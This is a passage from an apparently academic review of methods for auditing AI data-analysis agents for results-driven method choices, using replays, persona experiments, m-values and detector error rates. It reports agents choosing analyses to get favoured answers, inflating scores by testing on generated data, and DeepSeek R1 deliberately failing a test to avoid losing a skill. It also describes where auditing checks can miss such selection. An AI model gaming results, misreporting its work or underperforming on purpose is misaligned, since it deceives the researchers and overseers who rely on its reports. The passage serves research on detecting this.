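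A reader still needs the correction here, because false positives are equally frequent whatever the agent's motive. But an auditor would be wrong to cite the multiplier as proof that the agent picked a welcome answer.

The auditor can learn more about the motive by comparing favourable and unfavourable subsamples on which the diagnostics gave the same result, which in this example means subsamples with similar apparent drift. If the agent still reselects the analysis more often on the favourable ones, drift can't be the explanation, though a feature the auditor didn't think of might be. This matching follows the definition of an outcome-dependent choice, which holds the diagnostics fixed, but it leaves fewer replays to compare.

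Replays also measure the agent's general tendency rather than explain a particular run. The immigration agent chose its analysis on 15.8% of favourable subsamples and 6.4% of unfavourable ones. Even if the p-value caused the whole difference, and a favourable one never deterred the agent from choosing the analysis, the agent would have made about 40% of its choices on favourable subsamples (6.4/15.8) even with an unfavourable result. Nobody can tell from these rates whether the original run was one of them.

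### What a multiplier near one leaves open

A multiplier near one doesn't rule out outcome-dependent choices either. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna a menu of 108 regressions on the immigration data and assigned it one of three selection rules. All three led to the same result on the full data, with p = 0.026.

| Rule | Reselected, favourable | Reselected, unfavourable | Multiplier | Lower bound |
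|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report the regression named in advance | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Report the most negative test statistic | 16.1% | 11.5% | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Report the named regression if negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 99% | 4.5% | 14.31 | 9.81 |

Under the second rule the agent chose a regression only by its result, yet the replays couldn't rule out a multiplier of one. This is probably because the regressions resemble each other. A subsample that makes one regression's estimate strongly negative tends to do the same to the others, so a favourable result does little to raise that regression's chance of being chosen.

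Rerunning the agent on subsamples could entirely miss the sign rule from the street lamp example. If lamps have no effect and the two estimates are independent, the sign of the simple slope is unrelated to either regression's two-sided p-value. The agent will then choose each method as often on favourable subsamples as on unfavourable ones, so the multiplier is exactly one. Reversing the safety scores would quickly expose this agent.

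Replays also miss selection among methods of calculating standard errors. The procedure assumes that each model comes with one fixed test, and the matching prompt tells the agent to ignore how it computed the uncertainty. An agent that tried four kinds of standard error and kept the one with p = 0.04 would count as having chosen the same analysis each time. This gap is serious because standard errors had the strongest association with the verdict in the red-card analyses that Balaji and colleagues examined.

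### Assumptions, cost and missing models

The correction assumes that the reported test would have been valid if someone had planned it in advance. If crowding confounds the simple regression, an agent that always reports that regression has a multiplier of one, but its p-value is still misleading.

Replaying the agent on subsamples also assumes that it selects in roughly the same way on small datasets as on the full one. A rival analysis may look promising with 410 restaurants but hopeless with 150, in which case the replays don't show how the agent selects on the full data. Running more replays doesn't fix this. The mathematical guarantee requires subsamples that are a small fraction of the data, and the simulations with agents used a tenth. The minimum-wage and immigration applications used more than a third, so the guarantee and simulations give them less support. For the street lamps,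 a tenth of the data would be four towns, too few for a useful regression.

Rerunning the agent on changed data requires independent units, which excludes time series and spatial data, including towns whose residents react to lighting in neighboring towns. The agent must also choose the same analysis often enough to measure, which it may not do if the prompt is to "find something interesting". Finally, the prompt must stay fixed. If the user saw a first result and asked for another approach, the user made part of the selection, and rerunning the agent won't reproduce that part.

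The method doesn't use the agent's reasons, but it does depend on the agent's description of its own analysis. For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6.1-Sol check the matches instead of relying on the weaker GPT-6-Luna.

Replays take much longer than regressions, and in some experiments the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run it. Sorting the subsamples first therefore adds little time, and a short pilot can show how to divide the replays between the two groups, which cut the number needed by a factor of three to five. The immigration result still took 1,000 replays and the minimum-wage result 3,000. With only 25 replays in each group, the 95% interval for the artificial chooser's corrected p-value was 0.44 wide on average, which is too wide to settle most cases.

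Finally, the original model may no longer be available. Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the code in The AI Scientist v2, in August 2025, so Luo and colleagues had to use OpenAI's o3-mini instead. Their results therefore describe a modified version of that system.

A newer model is a poor substitute for the one that produced the log. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents played analysts who were for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found significantly negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found significantly positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent got a significant result in the direction its role favored. Anyone who replayed a Sonnet 4.6 log on Sonnet 5.5 would have cleared an agent that had probably been biased.

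### Editing the prompt

Researchers can also hold the files mostly fixed and change what the agent believes about its situation. Aditya and Gerson call the search for the motives behind a model's actions "model forensics". In their main case, the model Kimi K2.5 had to improve a fundraising email to investors. It found a legal review in the company's files showing that the main client, a government agency in Myanmar, used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this to the investors in 65% of runs.

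The researchers had the model justify its edits, then removed the possible motives one at a time by rewriting the review.

| Motive | Disclosing runs that cited it | Disclosure after the edit (65% before) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting investors | 100% | 54% |
| Complying with the law | 97% | 56% |
| Ethical concerns | 84% | 35% |

The model cited human rights least often of the three motives, but human rights had by far the largest effect. The model's account was still of some use, because it put human rights first when the researchers made it rank its motives. Letting it list every respectable reason seems to have hidden which one mattered. The same may be true of a data-analysis agent that gives four reasons for adding fixed effects, and asking it to rank them takes almost no effort. But the ranking was credible here because it matched the results of the edits.

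One motive can also hide the effect of another. Moving the company's client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered disclosure only from 65% to 59%. After the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change lowered it from 19% to 3%. An auditor who removes the user's remark that lighting ought to help, and sees no change in the agent's choices, therefore can't conclude that the remark had no influence, because the agent's own expectations may have favored the same choices.

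Edits can change more than the researcher intends. Aditya and Gerson replaced surveillance of people with surveillance of vehicles to remove the ethical problem, but this probably also made the company look like a safer investment. In a related scenario, a general statement that the company's work was lawful lowered disclosure from 62% to 33%, while a statement citing specific laws lowered it only to 46%. They couldn't explain the difference. They advise reading the new logs after each edit and confirming the result with a different kind of test.

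An edit can also rule out a bad motive. DeepSeek R1 deliberately failed an arithmetic test in 60.5% of runs after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill and not deploy it. This looked like self-preservation, but the rate fell to 4.2% when the researchers made clear that the user wasn't asking for failure. An agent that always finds the effect its user hoped for may likewise have taken the hope as an instruction. Adding "I don't mind which way this comes out" to the request would test that.

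Changing the prompt reveals the influence of the request, and changing the data reveals the influence of the answer. For the street lamps, an auditor could do both at once. An agent that picks whichever method gives the user the desired sign would choose as follows:

| | User hopes lighting helps | User hopes lighting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as recorded | Fixed effects (+0.9) | Simple regression (−1.2) |
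| Scores reversed | Simple regression (+1.2) | Fixed effects (−0.9) |

An agent that follows the density check would use fixed effects in all four cells. One that distrusts negative slopes whatever the user wants would use fixed effects in the top row and the simple regression in the bottom row. Real agents will be less consistent, so each cell needs many runs. About 60 runs per cell would usually be enough to detect a difference between an agent choosing the simple regression 10% of the time in one cell and 30% in another.

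## What do many runs show that one log cannot?

A single log can't show what the same agent would have done with a different belief. To find out, researchers can give many agents the same data but opposing beliefs and compare the runs. Miao, Pritchard and Zou did this in their July 2026 study, the source of the two logs with nearly the same negative estimate. They also recorded every specification the agents fitted, so an auditor can see where a reported answer falls among thousands of others from the same data.

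### Opposing beliefs, the same data

The study covered four subjects:

| Subject | Data | Opposing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration and support for welfare programmes | About 152,000 survey respondents in 46 countries, 1985–2016 | Immigration laws should be tougher, or looser |
| Coffee and health | American health surveys of adults, 2013–2023 | Against coffee, or for it |
| Social media and teenagers' mental health | About 51,000 American high school students | Social media does harm, or probably doesn't |
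| Gut bacteria and body mass index | 5,912 participants in the American Gut Project | The bacteria matter, or probably don't |

For each subject, 20 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 received one belief and 20 received the opposite, for 160 runs in total. Each belief was part of a persona, a short description of the scientist the agent was to play. No persona asked for a particular result, and all ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously. But the pro-immigration persona also told the agent that it approaches empirical analysis "from this perspective", which is a stronger push than a statement of belief alone.

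Each agent worked in ten rounds. It fitted ten specifications, looked at the results, explained what it would change and fitted ten more. After the last round, it chose one of its 100 specifications as its headline finding.

On immigration, 34 of the 40 final reports passed review. In these, 12 of 17 anti-immigration agents reported that immigration had a significantly negative effect on support for welfare, and 9 of 17 pro-immigration agents reported a significantly positive one. The average z-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error, significant beyond about ±2) was −2.3 in the first group and +1.9 in the second. Gunsilius and colleagues read these averages off the study's figure and got a gap of 4.2, but the gap reported in the study's main text is 5.7. Measured in effect size, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams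 with opposing views who had analysed the same survey.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke the link between immigration and attitudes. The gap between the two groups of agents remained. This is probably the study's best evidence that the agents chose methods based on their results. With the real data, a pro-immigration agent might favour a measure because it knows from the literature which results that measure tends to give. That knowledge is useless after the shuffle, so the agent has to look at the estimates to find one that suits its belief. Many shuffles would be more convincing than one, because in a single shuffle an agent's habitual measure may favour its belief by luck.

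The gap also remained when Miao and colleagues told the agents which immigration measure and welfare score to use. The agents could then vary only things like the sample, the controls and the statistical method.

Most of the final reports passed review. An AI agent first repaired any major errors it found, such as faulty standard errors. GPT-5.4 then judged each analysis three times on whether a competent researcher could defend it. Across the four subjects, 86% passed. People with doctoral-level training in statistics rated 40 of the reports, with three raters for each, and 78% passed by majority vote. With only 40 reports, the true share could be from about 62% to 89%. All these reviewers saw a summary of the chosen specification without the other 99, so they could judge whether it was sound but not why the agent had picked it.

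### From the first round to the final choice

Since the agents worked in rounds, Miao and colleagues could see when the two groups moved apart. Let G₁ be the gap between the groups' average estimates in the first round, G₁₀ the gap in the tenth, and G_final the gap between the findings they chose to report. Then

exploration = G₁₀ − G₁, and selection = G_final − G₁₀.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 agents who believe in street lighting and 20 sceptics analyse the lamp data in this way:

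| | Believers' average | Sceptics' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Round 10 | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Final choice | +1.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |

Exploration contributes 0.5 to the final gap and selection 0.9. The other 0.2 was there from the start.

In the real experiment, the gap grew between the first and tenth rounds and again at the final choice, so the agents differed in what they tried as well as in what they reported. An auditor who compared an agent's headline result with its other 99 specifications would detect only the difference in reporting, because by the tenth round the alternatives in the log were already skewed in the agent's direction.

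The growth during exploration could also have come from the instructions, which began every round by telling the agent to recall its perspective on the question. Ten reminders could push an agent further towards its belief even if it ignored every estimate. The widening at the final choice is harder to explain by reminders, because the agent was choosing among finished analyses with all their results in view. It might have chosen by some feature of the method that is correlated with the answer, but the gap on shuffled data makes this less likely.

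### Two logs side by side

In the pair of logs, the anti-immigration agent got a negative estimate and accepted it. The pro-immigration agent got nearly the same estimate, called it confounded and added country fixed effects.

Neither log is suspicious by itself. Analysts often accept a first estimate, and a comparison between countries is usually open to confounding. But the two agents had the same model, data and task, so both could have found any sign of confounding in the data. They differed in their beliefs, and each responded to the estimate in a way that suited its own belief.

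The remaining alternative is chance, since two agents with the same persona can also respond differently. One pair of runs can't rule this out, but counts over many runs could. Suppose 14 of 20 pro-immigration agents raised confounding after a negative estimate and only 4 of 20 anti-immigration agents did. Chance would rarely produce such a difference, although pro-immigration agents might be more careful in general. If anti-immigration agents raised confounding more often than pro-immigration agents after a positive estimate, greater care would no longer explain the pattern.

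Adding fixed effects was not a reliable way for the pro-immigration agent to get a positive estimate. Across all the specifications that passed review, fixed effects made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. The pair is therefore suspicious because of which estimate prompted the scrutiny, and an auditor who looks only for method changes that make the favored result more likely could miss this.

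### The choices each side favoured

Miao and colleagues also ran 20 agents with a neutral persona on the immigration question. The three groups produced more than 6,000 specifications, and 4,392 passed review. On a specification curve, 71% of the estimates were negative, and the curves for the opposing personas overlapped substantially.

The measure of immigration had the most influence on the estimate's sign. Other choices being equal, using the stock of immigrants multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, while using the flow of new arrivals multiplied them by 5.3. The odds of using a flow were 2.2 times as high for agents with the pro-immigration persona as for those with the anti-immigration persona, and the odds of using a stock were 0.62 times as high.

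To see whether this held for other choices, Miao and colleagues scored every option on how much more the pro-immigration agents used it than the anti-immigration agents did, and on how positive the estimates from analyses with that option were on average. The Spearman correlation between the two scores, which is 1 if they rank the options identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated, was 0.72. Each side therefore tended to use the options that produced the answers it believed in more often than the other side did.

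The correlation doesn't show how the agents came to favour those options. They may have learned during the run which ones gave welcome estimates, or known beforehand. Calculating the correlation separately for each round would help distinguish these cases, because a preference in the first specifications can't be a response to earlier results.

A classifier trained on descriptions of the specifications predicted the sign of the estimate with an AUC of 0.92. That figure may be too high, since specifications from the same run could appear in both the training and test data, and some were probably near copies. Even so, a judge familiar with a dataset might guess a masked result from the method alone.

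### Beliefs the agents already hold

Yang used beliefs that agents already had, rather than artificial ones from an assigned persona, and measured them by repeatedly asking the agents which of two claims was more likely. Besides the health records labelled as alcohol or vaccination data, the agents analysed election results and forecasts of whether an attack would succeed. The election results were labelled as American, Venezuelan or from "country X", and the forecasts as China against Taiwan, Turkey against Cyprus or two unnamed states.

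Across 1,800 runs, agents in all three domains answered yes most often when they already thought the claim likely and least often when they thought it unlikely, with the unnamed cases in between. Yang had built the data so that yes was the right answer in all three domains, so labels that fit the agents' beliefs made them more accurate, but the same tendency would lead them to wrong answers where those beliefs are false.

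A single log from this experiment would show an agent looking at election returns and reaching a conclusion, but only comparing runs across labels shows that the conclusion depended on the country's name. That comparison can't distinguish an agent that seeks accuracy from one that protects its beliefs, so Yang also checked the logs to see how long the agents had searched.

### Newer agents and the same personas

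In a replication by Gunsilius and colleagues, the effect of the personas disappeared with newer models. The gap in average z-statistics was 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the original, but only 0.4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.2 with GPT-6-Luna, both opposite in direction to the assigned beliefs. They also found that the original study's published data file assigned some respondents to the wrong country. The older model gave a similar gap on the faulty file and a corrected one, so the error probably doesn't explain the original result.

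Alizadeh and colleagues had found a similar null result when they put an anti-immigration belief in the prompt. The average estimates of Claude Code and Codex both moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Among human teams, the average estimate was −0.001 for those with neutral views on immigration and −0.013 for those against it. Human teams opposed to immigration also tended to combine the stock measure with a narrower set of countries, a pattern the agents didn't reproduce.

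Differences in study design may explain part of the contrast with Miao and colleagues' results. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the statistical models in each run, so their estimates leave out the final choice of a single headline estimate, where the gap had widened. The replication is better evidence that the AI model matters, because it kept the original prompts. Neither result shows that newer agents choose methods without regard to results. GPT-6-Luna ignored its persona here but reported a significant finding in nearly every job-programme dataset that contained no effect.

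### The m-value

The logged specifications can also serve as a yardstick for a result that somebody else reports. A p-value holds the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have turned up. The m-value holds the data fixed and considers other analyses that somebody might have run. Let D be the data, A an analysis drawn at random from a reference set of acceptable ones, T(D, A) its result and t₀ the reported result. Then

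m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀] }.

The formula takes whichever tail is smaller and doubles it, because the reported result could have been extreme in either direction. Nobody can list every acceptable analysis, so Miao and colleagues use agents to sample them, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes opposing personas for the question, along with a neutral one.
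2. Many agents with each persona analyse the data, and software logs every specification they fit.
3. AI reviewers discard specifications with serious errors.
4. A program counts how many of the rest are at least as extreme as the reported result.

Suppose the street lamp agent reports its fixed-effects estimate of +0.9 with p = 0.03 (z ≈ 2.2). Other agents' runs on the same data supply 200 acceptable specifications, and six of these have a z-statistic at least that large. The upper tail is 6/200, or 0.03, and m is twice that, or 0.06. If the 200 specifications were independent draws, the standard error of m would be 2 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 200), or about 0.024. But specifications from the same run resemble each other, so Miao and colleagues resample whole runs to calculate the uncertainty.

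If a report is a random draw from the reference set, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a 5% chance of being below 0.05. If an analyst instead draws 100 specifications and reports the one with the highest z-statistic, that chance rises to about 92%. With ten draws it is 22%, and with two it is exactly 5%, the same as with no selection, because the extra reports in the upper tail replace reports in the lower one. The m-value can therefore detect a long search but has no power to detect a single switch between two methods, which is the usual form of the sign rule.

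### Human analyses on the agents' scale

Miao and colleagues compared 897 specifications from 42 human teams with the 4,392 from the agents. The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and a human report had an m-value below 0.05 if it fell outside that range. Of the human reports, 13.5% fell outside it, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the agents' results. Among significant results, 40% of the humans' and 16.7% of the agents' fell outside it.

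This excess may reflect substantial selective reporting by the human teams, as the study argues, but there are other possible explanations. Only the agents' specifications had to pass a review for serious errors, so a human team that underestimated its standard errors could have reported an extreme z-statistic without selecting anything. About a fifth of the human specifications also used model types that the agents never tried. And because each team contributed many specifications, the 897 reports amount to far fewer independent cases, so the study's tiny p-values for the excess are too small.

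One human analysis had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Because of the doubling, this means that about 1.5% of the agents' specifications were at least as negative. The m-value measures distance from what the agents usually found, not from zero. They usually found negative effects, so a z-statistic of −5 would be ordinary while +3 would be extreme.

The whole reference set cost about $100 and can be used for every report on the same question. To test how much it depended on the agents, Miao and colleagues built another using Codex with GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 and agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 level. The classifications are a better test than the correlation, because both sets of m-values start from the same human z-statistics and would rank them alike whenever the two reference sets have similar midpoints. The 7%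 disagreement means that about 63 reports changed classification, when the original set had flagged only about 121.

### What an unusual answer can't show

An answer may be unusual because the method was better. If most agents overlooked population density, nearly all the street lamp specifications would be confounded in the same way, and estimates from the few that used fixed effects would lie in the tail. The review in step 3 doesn't prevent this, because it removes analyses with serious errors but gives a barely defensible specification as much weight as an excellent one.

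The m-value also depends on which agents supply the reference set, as Miao and colleagues acknowledge and Gunsilius and colleagues stress. If someone adds 100 specifications from agents with a very enthusiastic persona, and 20 of those specifications have a z-statistic of 2.2 or more, the upper tail grows to 26/300. The street lamp agent's m-value then rises from 0.06 to 0.17, although neither its analysis nor the data have changed. A new model can also change the m-value. If it does not respond to personas, the opposing instructions no longer produce the range of answers the method relies on.

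A reference set used to judge people's results should also resemble what people do. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' models with human ones on 174 choices and found no exact match among about 857,000 pairs. Of the choices in at least one of the two models, a typical Claude Code model shared 38% with a human model, and a typical Codex model shared 45%. Two human models share about as many as the Codex figure, so the lack of exact matches matters less than it seems. But both agents used a narrower range of country samples than the human teams, so a human result could look extreme because it came from a sample the agents seldom tried.

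Most importantly for an auditor, a result's position in the tail doesn't show how the analyst reached it. An analyst can plan an unusual analysis in advance and never run another, or search through many analyses and end up with an ordinary result. Gunsilius and colleagues found a case of the second kind, an immigration finding that GPT-6-Luna had chosen for its "clearest negative estimate". About 12% of 811 analyses from 60 runs were at least as negative, which gave the finding an unremarkable m-value of 0.23, yet the agent's selection multiplier for it was 2.42.

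## When is a sound change of method flagged by mistake?

An ordinary m-value can hide a method that an agent chose because of the result it gave. The opposite mistake is to flag an agent that changed its method for a good reason. Sometimes the change didn't depend on the result, and only the order of events in the log suggests that it did. In other cases the result did prompt the change, but a careful analyst would have reacted the same way.

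### Innocent patterns

| What happened | How it looks in the log | Evidence that it was innocent |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible value exposed a bug | The agent sees an estimate, edits the code and reports a different estimate | A reader can find the bug without knowing the estimate, and the agent repaired it in every specification |
| A model failed to converge | The agent fits one method, drops it and reports another | The software's warning came before the switch and recurs when someone reruns the command |
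| The script printed a diagnostic last | The estimate appears before the check that supposedly justified the method | The script contained the check, and the rule for using it, before its first run |
| The agent followed a planned branch | The agent switches methods after a regression | A plan saved before the first estimate names the condition, and the condition doesn't mention the answer |
| The agent ran a robustness check | Extra regressions follow a weak result | The report gives every version and keeps the planned one as its headline |
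| The agent was exploring | Many regressions, of which the report features one | The report calls the finding exploratory and gives the number of analyses beside it |

Bugs are the easiest to verify. If the street lamp file records missing safety scores as 999 and the first regression includes them, the estimate may be absurd and the agent will look for the cause. An auditor can open the file and see the 999s without knowing any estimate.

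Luo and colleagues recorded results that should have prompted such a search. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set, so an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%, having tested on a subsample or on data it had generated itself. If an agent noticed such a score and went back to the supplied data, its log would show a change of method, and the change would be proper.

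Convergence failures are harder to judge. For some models, the software improves a first guess step by step until the estimates stop changing. If they never do, it prints a warning but often prints the unreliable estimates too, so the agent has seen a result before it changes the method. The auditor should check whether the agent kept any other model that gave the same warning. If it kept only those with favorable estimates, it probably dropped this one because of its estimates rather than the warning.

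A late diagnostic should be dated by when the agent wrote the command, not when the output appeared. An early command is only partial evidence that the change was sound, because an agent that prints ten diagnostics can later cite whichever one supports its preferred method. A planned change of method can still depend on the outcome, as in "add fixed effects if the slope is negative". Even a change that depends on a diagnostic can distort the p-value, as pretests do.

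Exploration is legitimate when readers can tell which ideas came from the data. Hitzig and Stegenga give the example of the economists Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, who evaluated a programme to reform local government in Sierra Leone. The economists wrote down three hypotheses before the programme began in 2005 and eight more when it ended in 2009, before they analysed the data. They added a twelfth while writing the paper, and marked which ones they had specified in advance. Hitzig and Stegenga argue that such a record is useful even when researchers depart from their plan, because readers can compare the old and new hypotheses to put a limit on how much searching the researchers could have done.

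### Reacting to a surprising answer

An agent that examines its code after an absurd estimate is making good use of Bayes' rule. Suppose that 10% of its first regressions contain an error, and that an error produces an absurd estimate 30% of the time, while a correct regression does so 2% of the time. The chance that an absurd estimate comes from an error is then

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 62.5%.

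When an estimate is ordinary, the chance of an error is only 7.4%, so an agent with time for only a few checks should use them on the absurd estimates.

A surprising result justifies an extra check only if errors produce it much more often than correct analyses do. A coefficient with an unwelcome sign rarely meets that condition. If 10% of regressions are faulty, and the slope is negative in 50% of the faulty ones and 40% of the correct ones, the chance of an error is 12% after a negative slope and 8% after a positive one. That difference is too small to justify checking only the negative slopes.

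Such one-sided checking biases the results even if every repair is correct. Suppose that out of 100 runs, errors raise the slope in five and lower it in five. If the lowered slopes come out negative and the agents check only negative slopes, they repair those five errors and leave the five that raised the slope. The average estimate is then too high, though a reviewer who inspects the repairs will approve all of them.

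To tell reasonable caution from biased scrutiny, an auditor can compare how the agent reacts to equally implausible answers in both directions. An increase of 500 points on a 100-point safety scale is as suspicious as a decrease of 500. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, two runs of Agent Laboratory had a training accuracy of exactly 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance, so the training had probably failed. A system that investigated those runs but accepted a score of 100% would be scrutinizing bad results more than good ones. The auditor can also check when the agent stopped making changes. A repair is more credible if the agent keeps it after the answer gets worse.

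### How many flags are right

Even a useful detector produces mostly false flags when the fault is rare. The judge that Luo and colleagues tested on post hoc selection caught 67% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged 27% of sound ones. If π is the share of runs at fault, the share of flags that are right is

0.67π / (0.67π + 0.27(1 − π)).

For 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Runs at fault | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
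|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 335 | 135 | 71% |
| 100 | 67 | 243 | 22% |
| 20 | 13 | 265 | 5% |

This judge flags 67% of faulty runs and 27% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by about 2.5. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7% if 10% of runs are at fault, or to 1.4% if 2% are.

There is no single figure for π, the rate of outcome-dependent selection, and the experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues suggest that it varies greatly between agents and tasks. The same flag deserves more weight where selection is common, as it was for GPT-6-Luna on the job-programme data.

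A team can estimate π, the share of runs at fault, from the share that the judge flags. They subtract 0.27, the rate at which the judge flags sound runs, and divide by 0.40, the difference between its flag rates for faulty and sound runs. If a tenth of runs are at fault, the judge flags 31% of all runs, and the formula gives (0.31 − 0.27)/0.40 = 10%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the flag rate for sound runs. If that rate were 19%, the bottom of its plausible range, the same 31% would imply that a quarter of runs were at fault. If it were 36%, the top of the range, the formula would give a negative number.

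### Thirty decisions in one log

Checking every decision separately creates the same problem for the auditor that multiple tests create for the analyst. Suppose a sound log contains 30 independent decisions and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 5%. The chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%.

Balaji and colleagues found about 18 decisions per analysis on the red-card question. If each sound decision has an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, an analysis with 18 sound decisions has about a 60% chance of containing at least one that does. An auditor who writes up the worst-looking decision in each log can therefore make most sound agents appear to have chosen methods based on their results.

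Lowering the rate to 0.17% per decision would keep the chance of any false flag in the log to about 5%, but a detector that strict would miss many real cases. Another option is to act only on logs with several flags, since a sound log with 30 decisions has four or more false flags only 6% of the time. But this rule would miss an otherwise careful agent that switched methods once because of the result, and one switch may be enough to reverse the conclusion.

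The decisions in a real log aren't independent. If terse comments make the detector more likely to flag a decision, it may flag ten decisions in a terse agent's log for that one reason. Fewer sound logs then contain any flags, but the ones with flags have more of them, so counting flags is less reliable than one would expect from the 6%.

### Judges who know the result

An auditor usually knows how the analysis came out, and that knowledge can affect the verdict. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, together with their outcomes. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so a good outcome was no evidence of better thinking, but they still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good. One of the five experiments had only 20 participants, but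 Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists the replication as successful.

Hindsight bias, a related error, makes an outcome seem more predictable to people once they know it. An auditor who has seen fixed effects change an estimate from −1.2 to +0.9 may feel that the agent must have known this would happen. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a study in which language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility.

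Nakayashiki also tested whether models draw the wrong lesson from bad luck. In 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, and the records showed that one was clearly more reliable. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance and wrote a lesson for later runs. A fresh session of the same model then saw the records, the failure and the lesson, and picked a tool. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

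Some of those choices were defensible. The lessons had an effect of about 18 percentage points when the records didn't mention whether failures were independent, but only 4 points when the records described failures as independent one-off events. Without that description, a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had developed a fault, just as an absurd estimate can be a sign of a bug.

The 11.6% fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that let the writer conclude that nothing needed to change. Similar wording might help a judge that reads logs, although this experiment tested choices between tools, not audits. The effect was also small in five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

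Peer reviewers look harder for faults when a study finds no effect. The European Association of Science Editors' *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a randomised trial by Emerson, Warme and colleagues, in which 210 reviewers for two medical journals received one of two versions of an invented paper that differed only in whether the treatment worked. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.85 errors in the no-effect version and 0.41 in the positive one, and gave the identical methods sections average scores of 7.53 and 8.24 respectively. An auditor who expects agents to chase significance could have the opposite bias and find more faults when the result is significant.

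AI judges have other biases that could distort an audit. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and checks only whether the final result is right. Such a judge might condemn a sound change of method because the new estimate differs from the published one. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that models used statistical base rates in their own answers but condemned other people for doing so. The questions concerned gender and professions, where relying on base rates is morally sensitive, so the finding may not apply to data analysis. If it does, a judge could fault an agent for doubting an implausible estimate that the judge would also have doubted.

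Reviewers can disagree about whether a change of method is sound even when the result is hidden from them. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, points out that deciding which specifications are reasonable takes expertise and judgement, and that experts in the same field regularly disagree. Agreement was also low among the experts in the study by Manglik and colleagues. A detector's false-positive rate therefore depends partly on who decides which logs are sound. For example, a reviewer who thinks fixed effects are always needed for the street lamps will approve a switch to them that another reviewer considers unnecessary.

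### Is searching for a result ever warranted?

Philosophers disagree about whether p-hacking causes the harm statisticians usually attribute to it. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, contrasts two views using the example of a researcher who compares two groups and gets p = 0.061, then removes an outlier, gets p = 0.032 and reports only the second result.

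On the view the philosopher Deborah Mayo defends, the procedure consisted of both tests, so its false-positive rate is higher than the 5% the report implies. The increase is slight here because the two tests are nearly identical. Mayo argues that a search often produces impressive results by chance alone, so finding one is little reassurance.

Rubin replies that the false-positive rate for the whole search applies only to the claim that at least one of the two null hypotheses is false. The researcher made a different claim, about the data without the outlier, and the test of that claim has a 5% false-positive rate whatever else the researcher tried. Rubin compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs and announcing only the positive result. Testing the other 19 doesn't make the test less accurate for the athlete who failed it.

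The comparison is less convincing when all the tests address one question. Each athlete is a separate case, but someone reading about street lamps wants to know whether lighting makes people feel safer, not whether it does so under one specification. The job-programme experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues showed false-positive rates for both individual tests and whole reports. GPT-6-Luna's individual tests were sound, as Rubin would expect, but nearly all its reports led with a false positive, and a reader would face the rate for reports. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can mislead readers about the broader claim, but doesn't count this as an inflated false-positive rate.

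The two sides disagree less when the report includes both results. Rubin's suggested wording reports p = 0.061 with the outlier and p = 0.032 without it as separate findings. The second test may still have been outcome-dependent, since the researcher might not have run it if the first had been significant. A detector that flagged it would then be right about the choice, but readers who saw both results wouldn't be misled about what the researcher had found.

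Hitzig and Stegenga defend a middle position. They measure how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E), which compares how likely the evidence is if H is true with how likely it is overall. Searching for evidence that fits H raises both probabilities, because it makes such evidence easier to find whether or not H is true. For example, if a planned test has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, a search that changed this to 0.9/0.3 = 3 would weaken the support, while one that changed it to 0.9/0.15 = 6 would strengthen it.

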